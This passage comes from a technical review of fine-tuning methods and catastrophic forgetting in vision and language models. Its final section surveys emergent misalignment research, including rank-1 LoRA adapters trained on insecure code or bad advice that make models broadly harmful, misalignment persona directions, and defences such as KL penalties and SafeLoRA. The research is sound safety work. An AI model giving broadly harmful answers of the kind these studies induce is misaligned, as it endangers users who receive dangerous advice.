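where W₀ is the pretrained matrix, ΔW is LoRA's update and uσvᵀ is the intruder. Setting λ to 1 changes nothing, and setting it to 0 removes the intruder.

| Model and data | Rank | λ | Change in task accuracy | Change in forgetting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa, question pairs (QQP) | 8 | 0.7 | 0.0% | −33.2% |
| RoBERTa, sentence pairs (MultiNLI) | 1 | 0.1 | −18.7% | −13.3% |
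| Llama-2-7B, mathematics | 256 | 0.3 | −0.1% | −33.3% |
| Llama-2-7B, mathematics | 16 | 0.3 | −15.0% | −46.5% |
| Llama-2-7B, code | 64 | 0.7 | +0.3% | −4.3% |

Shrinking a pretrained direction of similar strength instead increased forgetting, so the benefit is specific to intruders. Mildly shrinking an intruder usually reduced accuracy only slightly. At very low ranks, though, removing most of an intruder also removed much of what the model had learned, as one would expect when the module has only one or a few directions to store it in. The benefit varied widely, but shrinking the strongest intruder never removed much more than half of the forgetting. Weaker intruders may account for some of the rest.

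The experimenters also trained RoBERTa on six tasks in turn, merging each LoRA module into the weights before starting the next task. Performance on earlier tasks fell faster than with full fine-tuning at every rank, and fastest at the lowest ranks, because each task added its own intruders. Keeping a separate module for each task would avoid this, so the protection comes partly from being able to remove the module, which merging gives up.

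### Protecting the parameters that matter

Two later methods try to reduce forgetting by choosing which parameters to hold in place. Sliwa, Schneider and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Forgetting in Low-Rank Adaptation*, add a penalty to LoRA training:

task error + (λ/2) Σⱼ Fⱼ(wⱼ − wⱼ⁰)².

Here wⱼ is one of LoRA's parameters, wⱼ⁰ is its starting value, and Fⱼ estimates how much the model's old abilities depend on wⱼ. F is computed before training by running a few examples of older tasks through the model and squaring the gradient for each parameter. If one parameter has a hundred times the F of another, moving it a tenth as far adds the same penalty.

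They trained Llama-3.2-3B on GSM8K at rank 16 and measured retention with the same three tests as in the Llama-2-7B experiments. For comparison, they also tried a uniform penalty, with the same F for every parameter. For each penalty, they chose one strength to favour retention and another to favour learning.

| Method | Retention | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| LoRA without a penalty | 60.9% | 24.8% |
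| Weighted penalty, favouring retention | 64.9% | 24.0% |
| Uniform penalty, favouring retention | 65.7% | 18.4% |
| Weighted penalty, favouring learning | 63.5% | 25.3% |
| Uniform penalty, favouring learning | 63.3% | 24.8% |

Adding either penalty to LoRA raised retention by more than two points without reducing learning. Weighting the parameters mattered mainly when the penalty was strong. In that case, the uniform penalty lowered the GSM8K score by 6.4 points and the weighted penalty lowered it by 0.8. At milder settings the two were indistinguishable, because GSM8K scores varied by one or two points between runs.

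The examples used to calculate F came from the same three tests that measured retention, which could make the method look more effective than it is. But Sliwa and colleagues found that the penalty also reduced forgetting on the other tests when they calculated F from only WinoGrande or only ARC-Challenge examples.

Lin, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Parameter Importance is Not Static*, freeze only the most important 1% of the model's own parameters and train the other 99%, reversing the usual proportions. Their method estimates importance from a running average of squared gradients, rescales the scores within each layer, and chooses a new 1% every 500 steps. When they trained Llama-3-8B, the overlap between the first and last selections was 44.7%.

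The model trained on mathematics, logic, code and conversation in successive stages. Its average score across these tasks was 7.98 out of 10, compared with 7.68 when the same 1% of parameters stayed frozen throughout and 7.32 for full fine-tuning on all the tasks mixed together. Freezing 2% or more lowered the score, as did freezing 0.5%. The choice of parameters to freeze can evidently matter more than the number frozen, because training almost any small module freezes far more parameters than this method does.

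The gain may not come from remembering earlier tasks. The running average keeps 99% of its value at each step, so after 500 steps a past gradient has less than 1% of its original weight (0.99⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 0.007). The scores therefore mostly reflect the new task by the first new selection after a change of task. The method may work by holding back the parameters that the current data push hardest, which would be closer to ordinary regularisation. Lin and colleagues tested the models only on the fine-tuning tasks, so the results do not show whether the models kept their abilities from pretraining.

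### Old abilities and unfamiliar versions of the new task

A model that keeps its old abilities does not necessarily handle unfamiliar versions of its new task. The retention tests in the code and mathematics experiments involve neither programming nor arithmetic. The learning tests do, but GSM8K's test questions are close to the mathematics training data, which includes rewritten questions from GSM8K's training set. Biderman and colleagues did not compare the methods on mathematics problems that differed from the training questions in controlled ways.

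Shuttleworth and colleagues describe models that forget less as having better out-of-distribution generalisation, where the out-of-distribution data are pretraining text and unrelated tasks. A reader could easily mistake this result about forgetting for evidence that LoRA copes better with new kinds of question.

Retention and out-of-distribution (OOD) accuracy should rise and fall together when the OOD data require an ability the model had before fine-tuning, as in the tests by He et al. in languages other than English.

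A model that has learned a shortcut, such as treating a date as the sign of a good review, can misjudge reviews that contain a date even if it has forgotten nothing.

The closest these studies come to a direct test is a reinforcement learning experiment. Thinking Machines trained Qwen3-8B on a large set of mathematics problems and tested it on separate problems from AIME, a difficult school competition. The model improved in almost the same way with LoRA, at several ranks, as with full fine-tuning. Restricting the update did no harm, but it brought no visible gain on the harder problems.

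## Limiting how far, or where, a model changes

A method that trains fewer parameters can still move a model further. Luo, Zhang and colleagues found in *Benchmarking Few-shot Transferability of Pre-trained Models with Improved Evaluation Protocols* that full fine-tuning moved the weights of a vision transformer much less than LoRA did. If staying close to the pretrained model is what preserves its abilities, developers could limit the distance directly and leave every parameter trainable. They could also choose which layers to change.

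### Small movements in many parameters

The benchmark draws its tasks from ten image datasets. Most tasks have between 2 and 15 classes, with at most ten training images per class. These sets are too small to hold out images for choosing a learning rate, so Luo and colleagues trained each method with a range of settings and averaged the predictions of the resulting models.

They write that full fine-tuning consistently outperforms parameter-efficient methods, a broader claim than their results support. Full fine-tuning of CLIP averaged 82.7%, against 81.5% for the best prompt-learning method. On classes absent from training, full fine-tuning raised CLIP's score from 69.3% to 71.3%, while the best prompt-learning method lowered it to 68.7%.

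Full fine-tuning did not outperform LoRA or adapters. With only CLIP's image encoder, full fine-tuning averaged 81.0%, LoRA 81.2% and adapters 81.4%. In a separate comparison over 6,000 tasks, LoRA was ahead by 0.85 points. We need to explain why full fine-tuning did not overfit badly on so few images.

Luo and colleagues looked for the answer in the size of the weight changes. For each Transformer block, they computed

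‖ΔW‖ = √(Σ ΔWᵢⱼ²),

where ΔW is the difference between the adapted and the original weights. This is the straight-line distance that training moved the block. It was 0.01 to 0.07 for full fine-tuning and 0.4 to 1.0 for LoRA. In a block with 7 million parameters, a distance of 0.07 means a typical change of about 0.00003 per parameter.

The two ranges are comparable as distances if LoRA's figure is for the product of its two matrices, which is what LoRA adds to the weights. They are less useful for comparing the methods themselves, because the distance depends heavily on the learning rate and the number of steps. Adam, the optimiser in these experiments, moves each parameter by roughly the learning rate at every step. LoRA usually needs a higher learning rate, and full fine-tuning would also have moved the weights further with a higher rate or more steps.

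Weight distance is also a poor guide to how much the features change. Luo and colleagues compared features before and after training using centred kernel alignment, which measures how similarly two sets of features arrange the same images. In the last few layers, full fine-tuning changed the features more than LoRA did, even though it moved the weights less.

They suggest that the short distance moved in full fine-tuning acts as a regulariser, because it keeps the weights inside the broad region of good solutions where pretraining left them. LoRA's larger movement, on this account, could take the weights out of that region and cause overfitting. But LoRA did at least as well on these tasks, so moving further did no visible harm. The measurements show that training a few parameters can move a model further than training all of them. Testing whether the distance itself matters requires an experiment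 that controls it.

### Penalties on weights and features

A simple way to control distance is to charge for it during training. The method known as L2-SP minimises

L_task + λ‖θ − θ₀‖²,

where θ₀ holds the pretrained weights, θ the current ones, and λ sets the price of moving. Ordinary weight decay has the same form with zero in place of θ₀.

The trouble with weight distance is that very different weights can compute the same thing. Doubling the weights that lead into a ReLU unit and halving those that lead out of it leaves the network's output unchanged, but L2-SP would charge for the move. Mukhoti, Gal and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning can cripple your foundation model; preserving features may be the solution*, therefore proposed a penalty on changes in the features, called LDIFS. It minimises

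L_task + (λ/N) Σᵢ ‖Φ_θ(xᵢ) − Φ_θ₀(xᵢ)‖²,

where x₁ to x_N are the training images and Φ lists the network's features for an image.

Φ includes features from several depths of the network. When Mukhoti and colleagues penalised changes in the last layer's features alone, the model forgot much more. One likely reason is that a network can reproduce its old final features on the training images while computing them differently, which changes its features on other images. Matching the intermediate features as well limits how differently the network can compute the final ones.

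They fine-tuned CLIP on ten image datasets, one at a time. To measure forgetting, they trained linear probes on the model's features for each of the other datasets, before and after fine-tuning, and compared the accuracies. The table gives averages over the ten fine-tuning tasks, and results for satellite images (EuroSAT) and house numbers (SVHN). In each pair, the first figure is accuracy on the new task and the second is the average change in accuracy on the other datasets, in percentage points.

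| Method | Ten tasks | EuroSAT | SVHN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 91.9 / −4.4 | 98.8 / −5.7 | 97.3 / −11.1 |
| Probing then fine-tuning | 91.6 / −2.6 | 98.9 / −3.8 | 97.5 / −8.7 |
| Probing, then L2-SP | 90.7 / +0.3 | 98.2 / −0.9 | 96.5 / −2.1 |
| Probing, then LDIFS | 91.7 / +0.9 | 98.2 / +1.3 | 97.0 / −0.3 |

With either penalty, the model lost almost no accuracy on other tasks on average, even though training could change every parameter of the image encoder. L2-SP lowered accuracy on the new task by about a percentage point, while LDIFS barely lowered it. The gap was larger on German traffic signs, where accuracy was 95.0% with L2-SP and 97.8% with LDIFS.

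The LDIFS models moved further from the pretrained weights than the L2-SP models, but their features stayed closer to the original ones and they usually forgot less. The features also stayed close on datasets that the penalty never covered. When trained only on satellite images, LDIFS kept CLIP's features for ordinary photographs and traffic signs near their original values. Developers may therefore be able to protect a model's old abilities without having examples of them.

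LDIFS also reduced forgetting when Mukhoti and colleagues trained one model on three tasks in turn: house numbers, CIFAR-10 and a set of aerial images. By the end, a fully fine-tuned model had lost 7.1 points on house numbers, compared with 4.5 points for L2-SP after probing and 0.4 for LDIFS. The LDIFS model scored 95.0% on the aerial images, close to the 95.3% for full fine-tuning.

A retrained probe is a lenient test of forgetting. It shows whether the features still separate the old classes, given labelled examples, but CLIP can normally recognise classes from their names alone. Mukhoti and colleagues chose the probe because fine-tuning the image encoder can misalign its features with the text encoder, which makes CLIP worse at recognising classes by name even when the features still separate them. Someone who relies on class names could therefore lose more accuracy than the table shows.

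These experiments also do not test the new task on unfamiliar data. The other datasets are different tasks, so the results concern forgetting. Mukhoti and colleagues point out that using a penalty to preserve the pretrained model's behaviour will also preserve its biases.

### Averaging the old and new weights

Distance can also be reduced after training. Given the original weights θ₀ and the fine-tuned weights θ₁, a developer can build a model anywhere on the line between them:

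θ_α = (1 − α)θ₀ + αθ₁.

*Robust fine-tuning of zero-shot models* introduced this method for CLIP under the name WiSE-FT. Setting α = 0 gives the original model, and α = 1 gives the fine-tuned one. The distance from the original is α‖θ₁ − θ₀‖, so at α = 0.5 the model is half as far from the original as the fine-tuned model is. Any α between 0 and 1 scales down the whole change, which still affects the same parameters and has the same rank.

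In a linear model, averaging the weights averages the outputs. Suppose that, for a sketch of a dog, the original model scores "dog" 3 and "wolf" 1, while the fine-tuned model scores them 1 and 2. The averaged model scores them 2 and 1.5, so it correctly answers "dog". On a photograph like those in the fine-tuning data, the original model might be slightly wrong and the fine-tuned model clearly right, and the average would again be right. The averaged model can therefore be more accurate than either model when the two make different mistakes. Deep networks are not linear, so this isn't guaranteed, but averaging often works when one model started from the other.

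On shifted versions of ImageNet, Mai and colleagues' fully fine-tuned CLIP did worse than the restricted methods before averaging and better than them after it. This is good evidence that the size of the change had caused the loss of robustness, since averaging altered the size but not the direction. Mukhoti and colleagues found that adding averaging to the fine-tuning methods they compared reduced forgetting further.

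This works only if the original model has a usable output layer. CLIP has one because its text encoder can turn class names into a classifier, but a new head that starts at zero or at random is not usable. In the two-dimensional example from the linear-probing experiments, where the head starts at 0, the fine-tuned model correctly predicts 1 for its training example, but a model with weights halfway between the initial and fine-tuned values predicts only about 0.41.

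### Choosing which layers to change

In *Surgical Fine-Tuning Improves Adaptation to Distribution Shifts*, Lee, Chen and colleagues (2022) trained one block of layers at a time and froze the rest. They found that the best block to train depended on how the new data differed from the old.

Their problem is easier than the one in most of the earlier experiments. They trained a model on a large source dataset, fine-tuned it on a small labelled set from the new distribution, and tested it on more data from that distribution. They also used held-out data from the new distribution to choose the learning rate and decide when to stop. Someone who doesn't know what data a model will later be used on can't fine-tune it or choose these settings this way.

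They sorted the shifts into three groups. In an input-level shift, the pixels change but the objects do not, as when someone adds blur or noise to a photograph. In a feature-level shift, the classes stay the same but contain different subgroups, such as new species of bear. In an output-level shift, the relation between features and labels changes. The table gives accuracy on the new distribution.

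| Dataset | Shift | Best part to tune | No adaptation | Full fine-tuning | Best part only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, corrupted | input | first block | 52.6 | 79.9 | 82.8 |
| ImageNet, corrupted | input | first block | 18.2 | 50.7 | 51.6 |
| Living-17 | feature | middle block | 80.7 | 92.8 | 93.2 |
| Entity-30 | feature | middle block | 58.6 | 79.3 | 81.2 |
| CIFAR-10, labels swapped | output | last layer | 0.0 | 85.9 | 93.8 |
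| Waterbirds | output | last layer | 31.7 | 88.0 | 89.9 |
| CelebA | output | last layer | 27.8 | 82.2 | 86.2 |

Training a single block or layer beat full fine-tuning on all seven datasets, though by less than a point on corrupted ImageNet and Living-17. The largest gain came from a contrived case where Lee and colleagues reversed the numbering of CIFAR-10's ten classes. The features were already right and only the labels had changed, so training any layer but the last could only make the model worse.

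The choice of layers also mattered for less artificial shifts. On medical images from a new hospital, where the lighting differs, a CLIP vision transformer scored 95.6% when only its first layer was trained and 92.3% when all layers were. On satellite images from other regions and years, training the last three attention blocks gave 44.9% and full fine-tuning gave 38.9%. Training only the first layer gave 36.0%, hardly better than the 35.5% without adaptation.

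Lee and colleagues explain the pattern with a two-layer network, vᵀφ(Bx), where φ is a ReLU. Suppose a corruption multiplies each input x by an invertible matrix A. Replacing B with BA⁻¹ undoes the corruption exactly, because BA⁻¹Ax = Bx. Changing only the head v may not be enough, because the ReLU may discard information about the corrupted inputs before it reaches v. If instead every label y becomes ty, multiplying v by t solves the problem, but changing only B may not.

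This shows which layer can adapt, but training every layer could find the same solution. To explain why full fine-tuning does worse, the paper proves that it can distort features when new examples are scarce. The advantage of training only the first block shrank with more training data from the new distribution.

They also added noise to the weights of one block of a network, then retrained different parts. When the noise was in the first block, retraining that block restored accuracy to 92.5%, compared with 87.8% for retraining everything and 33.7% for retraining only the last layer. The last layer has the fewest parameters to train, so choosing what to retrain by that measure alone would have given the worst result.

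Limiting how far the parameters moved generally worked less well than choosing the right layers to train. Lee and colleagues let every parameter change but penalised the absolute size of the changes, which was more accurate than plain full fine-tuning on only three of seven datasets. Training the best single part of the model was more accurate than using the penalty on six of the seven.

For Waterbirds and CelebA, the small set from the new distribution was balanced, so the shortcut no longer predicted the label. The good results from training the last layer therefore agree with those of Kirichenko and colleagues, but do not imply that freezing the other layers would stop a model from learning a shortcut in the first place.

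### Spreading the update over many directions

Two updates can have the same number of parameters and move the weights equally far, yet affect the model quite differently. The squared distance ‖ΔW‖² is the sum of the squared singular values of ΔW, which measure how strongly the update acts in each of its separate directions. An update of distance 1 that acts in a single direction has a strength of 1. If an update of the same size is spread evenly over 768 directions, its strength in each is about 0.036, so no single feature of the input changes very much.

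Albert, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Higher Effective Rank in Parameter-efficient Fine-tuning using Khatri–Rao Product*, designed a module called KRAdapter to produce spread-out updates. It trains two small matrices, U with k₁ rows and V with k₂ rows, and builds each column of the update from the matching columns of both:

ΔWⱼ = uⱼ ⊗ vⱼ.

The symbol ⊗ means that each entry of uⱼ multiplies all of vⱼ, giving a column of k₁k₂ numbers. For a 1024 × 768 matrix, the size of one attention matrix in a large CLIP model, k₁ and k₂ are both 32. U and V then have 49,152 entries together, about as many as a LoRA module of rank 27. The LoRA update can act along at most 27 directions, while KRAdapter's can act along all 768.

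A matrix with singular values 1, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01 has a full rank of 4 but acts almost as if its rank were 1. Albert and colleagues say a matrix has high effective rank when its singular values are more even. They prove that KRAdapter's update has full rank when U and V are random. The theorem does not cover trained matrices or guarantee even singular values, so the claim of high effective rank after training relies on measurements.

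When several kinds of module were trained to copy a given matrix as closely as possible, KRAdapter copied most matrices better than LoRA did, including the change that full fine-tuning on ImageNet makes to CLIP. LoRA did better on a low-rank matrix. Two other full-rank methods, RandLoRA and Krona, copied CLIP's fine-tuning change poorly but still performed well on real tasks, so a module evidently does not have to imitate full fine-tuning to be useful.

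On eleven image datasets, the full-rank methods clearly outperformed LoRA with the same number of parameters. For the largest CLIP model, they could also beat full fine-tuning, which Albert and colleagues attribute to less overfitting. They report that KRAdapter was more accurate on out-of-distribution data than LoRA and the other full-rank methods, and link this to its high effective rank.

The link is plausible, but KRAdapter differs from LoRA in its structure and starting point as well as in how evenly its updates are spread, and it may respond differently to the learning rate. Shuttleworth and colleagues' work on LoRA gives the idea some independent support, since the strong new directions they found in LoRA models were associated with forgetting. A more direct test would keep the module the same and vary only how evenly its update is spread.

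### Distance between outputs

*RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) found that how much a model's answers changed on the new task predicted forgetting better than any internal measure it tested, such as changes in weights or features.

Their measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard way to compare two probability distributions. For an input x, let π₀(y|x) be the probability that the original model gives to answer y, and π(y|x) the probability after fine-tuning. The divergence is

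KL(π₀‖π) = Σ_y π₀(y|x) ln(π₀(y|x) / π(y|x)),

averaged over inputs from the new task. It is zero when the two models agree exactly. It becomes very large when the tuned model almost rules out an answer that the original thought likely.

Models with equal accuracy can differ widely on this measure. Suppose a network classifies handwritten digits as even or odd, and any even digit is a correct output for an even image. For one even image, the original model gives 50% to "4", 30% to "8" and 20% to "7". Two tuned models could both raise the total for even digits to 99%. One could cut "7" to 1% and raise the other two in proportion, for a divergence of about 0.43. The other could put 98% on "8" and 1% on each of the others, for a divergence of about 2.20.

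Shenfeld and colleagues used this task in a controlled experiment. They first trained a small network on both digits and pictures of clothing, then on digits alone, and measured how much it forgot about clothing. In supervised fine-tuning, they trained the network to name a particular even or odd digit, chosen arbitrarily from the acceptable ones. In reinforcement learning, they rewarded any acceptable digit. The table shows how well different measures predicted forgetting, where an R² of 1 is a perfect fit.

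| What changed | Measure | R² |
|---|---|---|
| Answers on the new task | KL(π₀‖π) | 0.96 |
| Answers on the new task | KL(π‖π₀) | 0.93 |
| Answers on the new task | L2 distance | 0.56 |
| Weights | L1 distance | 0.34 |
| Weights | L2 distance, weighted by importance to the old task | 0.58 |
| Internal features | L2 distance | 0.55 |

Weight distance was a weak predictor even when parameters were weighted by how much the old task depended on them, an idea Sliwa and colleagues also used in their LoRA penalty. Rank could not explain the differences because every method produced a full-rank change.

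Feature distance also predicted poorly, but penalising it can still work, as it does in LDIFS. Limiting changes to the features also limits changes to the answers to some extent, and that may be enough. Features can also change a great deal without affecting any answer, which would make feature distance a weaker predictor.

The experiment gives some evidence that the change in answers causes forgetting. For the digit task, Shenfeld and colleagues could calculate which acceptable labels were closest to the original model's predictions. Supervised fine-tuning on these labels caused less forgetting than reinforcement learning, although ordinary supervised fine-tuning had caused more.

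They also compared the two kinds of training on larger models. They trained Qwen2.5-3B, an Alibaba language model, on mathematics, chemistry questions and the use of software tools, and a robot-control model on picking up a can. With reinforcement learning, performance on earlier tasks stayed nearly constant as the new skill improved, but with supervised fine-tuning it fell sharply. The reinforcement-learning models stayed close to the originals without an explicit penalty. They learned from their own answers, so training mostly raised the probability of answers that were already fairly likely.

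How much a model forgot seems to have depended more on where its training answers came from than on whether they included mistakes. Shenfeld and colleagues tested whether reinforcement learning preserves old abilities because it also teaches a model which answers are wrong. On the chemistry questions, a version that rewarded correct answers and ignored incorrect ones preserved old abilities about as well as one that used both. A method that used both good and bad answers from an outside source caused about as much forgetting as ordinary supervised fine-tuning.

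For the language models, KL divergence predicted forgetting with an R² of 0.71, well below the figure for digits. Shenfeld and colleagues attributed the difference to noisy measurements. *Retaining by Doing* (2025), a concurrent study, suggests that the relationship itself is weaker. It confirms that reinforcement learning forgets less, but finds a correlation of only 0.52 between KL divergence and forgetting across its models, methods and datasets, so a linear fit explains about 27% of the variation. Some models forgot less than others despite having a larger divergence.

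### Distance or parameter count

How far a model moves from the original explains the forgetting results better than the number of trainable parameters does. Full fine-tuning with LDIFS preserved almost everything that Mukhoti and colleagues measured, and supervised and reinforcement learning caused very different amounts of forgetting with the same number of trainable parameters. Distance could also explain why LoRA usually causes less forgetting than full fine-tuning but can cause more at a high learning rate. Training few parameters would help only when it keeps the model's answers close to the original ones. Comparing LoRA and full fine-tuning at the same KL divergence would test this directly.

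A model's distance from its pretrained state can be measured in several ways, and weight distance, the easiest to limit, is among the least informative. Penalising it with L2-SP works, but it predicted forgetting poorly in the digit experiment. In the few-shot benchmark, LoRA moved the weights further than full fine-tuning but changed the deep features less.

There is less evidence about accuracy on OOD data. The averaging result for CLIP suggests that how far a model changes matters more than where, since shrinking the change was enough to make full fine-tuning more robust than the small modules. On Living-17, however, Kumar and colleagues found that a penalty on weight distance recovered only about half of linear probing's gain over full fine-tuning. Lee and colleagues' results depended mainly on which layers could change, and the best choice of layers varied with the distribution shift.

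None of these distances can reveal a shortcut if measured only on the training data. On photographs of cows standing on grass, a model that detects the animal's shape and one that detects grass can give identical answers, and so have the same KL divergence from the original model. Penalising distance favours whichever feature the model can use with less change, which may be the grass.

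## Broad misbehaviour learned through a very small adapter

Fine-tuning a language model on a narrow set of bad examples, such as code with hidden security flaws, can make it give harmful answers to unrelated questions, an effect called emergent misalignment. *Emergent Misalignment* (Betley, Tan and colleagues, 2025) described it in GPT-4o models that praised Nazis and gave dangerous medical advice after training on insecure code. The effect is a hard test of whether training only a small module keeps the changes in behaviour close to the task.

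A single rank-1 LoRA module can be enough to cause broad misbehaviour. Some defences that limit changes in the model's answers have worked much better at preventing this than using a small module, but they can also stop the model from learning legitimate tasks.

### A single direction

Turner, Soligo and colleagues (2025) produced cleaner examples of the effect in *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, using questions answered with bad advice on medicine, finance or extreme sports instead of code. According to *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026), Turner and Soligo's team found broad misbehaviour in Qwen, Llama and Gemma models after full fine-tuning and after training a single rank-1 adapter. According to *In-Training Defenses against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues, 2025), rank-1 modules in a few layers can consistently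 cause this misbehaviour in models with as few as 0.5 billion parameters.

In the usual test, a model answers eight open-ended questions unrelated to its training data, many times each. A second language model scores every answer from 0 to 100 for alignment (whether the answer is free of harmful intent or content) and for coherence. An answer counts as misaligned if it scores below 30 for alignment and above 50 for coherence. Without the coherence threshold, a model that produces nonsense could look malicious.

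At rank 1, LoRA's two matrices shrink to two vectors, a and b. For an input x, the module adds

α(bᵀx)a

to the output of the pretrained matrix. Since bᵀx is a single number, the module can only push the output along one fixed direction, by an amount that depends on the input. For a 4096 × 4096 matrix, it has 8,192 trainable numbers, or about 0.05% of the original.

A low-rank update can still be strong. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) reproduced the broad misbehaviour by fine-tuning Qwen2.5-14B on bad financial advice, with both a rank-1 and a rank-32 module. The rank-1 module had an α of 256, so the usual LoRA formula multiplies the product of its two matrices by 256, compared with 2 for the rank-32 module.

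Rao and colleagues then trained the models on good financial advice. The misbehaviour largely disappeared within 40 examples, and more bad advice did not bring it back. But the good answers were much longer than the bad ones. When the researchers matched the lengths, the original effect remained, but bad advice could now make a corrected model misbehave again.

### Rank and full fine-tuning

Drake and Eberstadt (2026), in *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, trained Qwen2.5-32B on insecure code and found that broad misbehaviour decreased as adapter rank increased. If limiting the adapter made training more local, misbehaviour should have increased with rank. Models trained on code often answer ordinary questions in code, so the table also gives the misbehaviour rate among coherent answers in prose.

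| Misaligned answers | Rank 1 | Rank 8 | Rank 32 | Rank 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of all answers | 10.4% | 7.4% | 5.1% | 1.3% |
| Share of coherent prose answers | 15.8% | 10.9% | 6.6% | 3.1% |

In Drake and Eberstadt's main comparison, 3.4% of answers were misaligned after rank-32 LoRA training and 0.3% after full fine-tuning. The difference held across four training runs of each kind. They also tried full fine-tuning with three learning rates and up to three passes through the data, and at most 1.6% of coherent prose answers were misaligned, so a poorly chosen learning rate is unlikely to explain the difference.

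They suggest that a low-rank module has too little capacity to learn insecure coding as a separate skill, so it can reduce its training error more easily by strengthening a general tendency towards bad behaviour that the model already has. Full fine-tuning has enough capacity to learn the separate skill. This resembles the planted-token results, in which low-rank modules relied more on an easy cue, although here the easy solution is a general behaviour rather than a word in the text.

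Full fine-tuning can also cause broad misbehaviour. After full fine-tuning on bad medical advice, about 22% of the same model's answers were misaligned, compared with 1% after training on good medical advice. Drake and Eberstadt also cite earlier work in which full fine-tuning on insecure code misaligned GPT-4o. They did not test LoRA on the medical data, so their results don't show whether rank matters there. Nor did misbehaviour peak at low rank in their 7- and 14-billion-parameter models, which misbehaved in about 2% of answers or fewer after LoRA training on insecure code.

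Training on insecure code seems to cause little broad misbehaviour in many open models. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) trained rank-32 modules on insecure code for 12 open models and compared each model with a copy trained on secure code. Only two models, both with more than 200 billion parameters, were significantly more misaligned in both of their training runs, and three others were significantly more misaligned in one run. Bad advice can have a much larger effect. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), training on risky financial advice raised the misaligned share of Llama-3.3-70B's answers from 0% to 40.7%.

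The percentages also depend on the questions and the scoring. Schreiber and Goldstein note that Betley and colleagues chose their eight questions partly because the answers were interesting. GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to about 20% of those, but to 6% of a set of 48 questions fixed in advance. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) cites evidence that changing the judge or threshold substantially shifts the rates for the same answers. Comparisons within one experiment, such as those between ranks, are therefore more informative than comparisons between papers.

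### Why the narrow solution is harder to learn

A model could fit examples of bad medical advice in at least two ways, by learning to give bad advice only about medicine or by learning to give harmful answers in general. Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2026) compared the two in *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard*.

Kaczér and colleagues, describing this work, report that a penalty on the KL divergence between the trained model and the original let the model learn the narrow misbehaviour without the broad kind. But this narrow solution had a higher training error than the general one. It was also less stable, since a little more training without the penalty made the misbehaviour spread to other subjects.

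Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, looked for a narrow solution by changing the learning schedule. They found no strong run in which the model behaved better on broad questions while fitting the training data equally well. They tried this on only one narrow dataset, so the result modestly supports the idea that ordinary training favours the general solution.

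Drake and Eberstadt looked for the general tendency in the internal features of Qwen2.5-32B. They subtracted the average features during aligned answers from the average during misaligned answers, and called the resulting direction a misalignment persona. Adding this direction to a different model with the same pretraining made 2.8% of its answers misaligned, compared with about 1.1% for a random direction. Removing the corresponding direction from a model trained on bad medical advice cut its rate of misaligned answers from 21% to 10%. So the direction contributes to the misbehaviour but does not account for all of it.

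They also tested whether using this direction helped with the coding task. Before fine-tuning, pushing the model's features along it reduced the error on insecure code, with a slope of −0.52, while a random direction gave a slope of about zero. Pushing along the same direction also reduced the error on secure code, with a slope of −0.37, so most of the benefit had little to do with security flaws. By the end of full fine-tuning, the model had another way to do the task, and the slope on insecure code was only −0.004.

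Fine-tuning might instead cause broad misbehaviour by making a model forget the training in good behaviour that it received after pretraining. Schreiber and Goldstein favour an explanation of this kind because models that started out better aligned tended to deteriorate more. Drake and Eberstadt's measurements suggest that forgetting is not the full explanation. In their models that had received such training, LoRA and full fine-tuning moved features back towards the pretrained state by similar amounts, on both secure and insecure code. Only LoRA on insecure code also moved features towards the misalignment direction and caused substantial broad misbehaviour. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* notes that the causes remain contested.

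### General features can spread bad behaviour

The rank-1 results support step 4 of the argument for restriction, that a small module must reuse what the pretrained model already has. A push along one direction cannot encode how to misbehave in conversations about money, power and history. That knowledge has to come from the rest of the model, much as it does with Gröger and colleagues' shift adapter.

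The problem is the inference from step 4 to step 5. Pretrained features are useful because they apply to many inputs, including inputs absent from the fine-tuning data. If training strengthens a general feature, the effect may carry over to new tasks, whether the feature is for careful reasoning or harmful advice. For example, a model that learns from bad medical answers and then gives bad financial advice has generalised widely, but in a way the developer did not want.

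Step 1 also needs a qualification. Pretraining on broad data teaches a model about deception and cruelty as well as medicine and programming. If all the features it learns stay intact, the fine-tuning data determines which ones it uses.

### Limiting changes in behaviour

One reply is that developers restricted the wrong thing, because a rank limit does not limit how much the model's answers can change. A KL penalty discourages those changes directly. Kaczér and colleagues tested such a penalty with Qwen2.5-7B and rank-32 LoRA, using bad examples about code, law, medicine and security.

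They compared the KL penalty with three alternatives. LDIFS penalises changes in internal features. Interleaving mixes ordinary, harmless instructions into the training data, here an extra 5%. SafeLoRA changes the module after training. It starts from the difference between the aligned model's weights and the original pretrained ones,

V = θ_aligned − θ_pretrained,

and uses V to project each LoRA update. If an update is too unlike its projection, SafeLoRA replaces the update with the projection.

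The table shows misaligned answers averaged over the four harmful datasets. The last two columns give accuracy on two legitimate tasks: arithmetic with the meanings of the symbols swapped, at the hardest level, and answering questions in Faroese, a language that is rare in training data.

| Defence | Broad misbehaviour | Misbehaviour on the training subject | Swapped arithmetic | Faroese questions |
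|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18.8% | 35.7% | 37.7% | 41.6% |
| KL penalty | 1.6% | 19.2% | 0.0% | 44.6% |
| LDIFS | 18.8% | 36.0% | 37.7% | 39.5% |
| SafeLoRA | 10.8% | 20.5% | 32.0% | 43.8% |
| Interleaving | 2.2% | 35.5% | 37.0% | 43.9% |

The KL penalty removed more than 90% of the broad misbehaviour on every dataset. It did not affect how well the model learned Faroese, but the model learned none of the swapped arithmetic, whose correct answers the original model would almost never give. The penalty applied to the training examples, so it discouraged the model from learning the task whether the task was harmful or harmless. A penalty on unrelated prompts would leave the model freer to learn the task, but the developer would have to choose prompts that cover the behaviour worth protecting.

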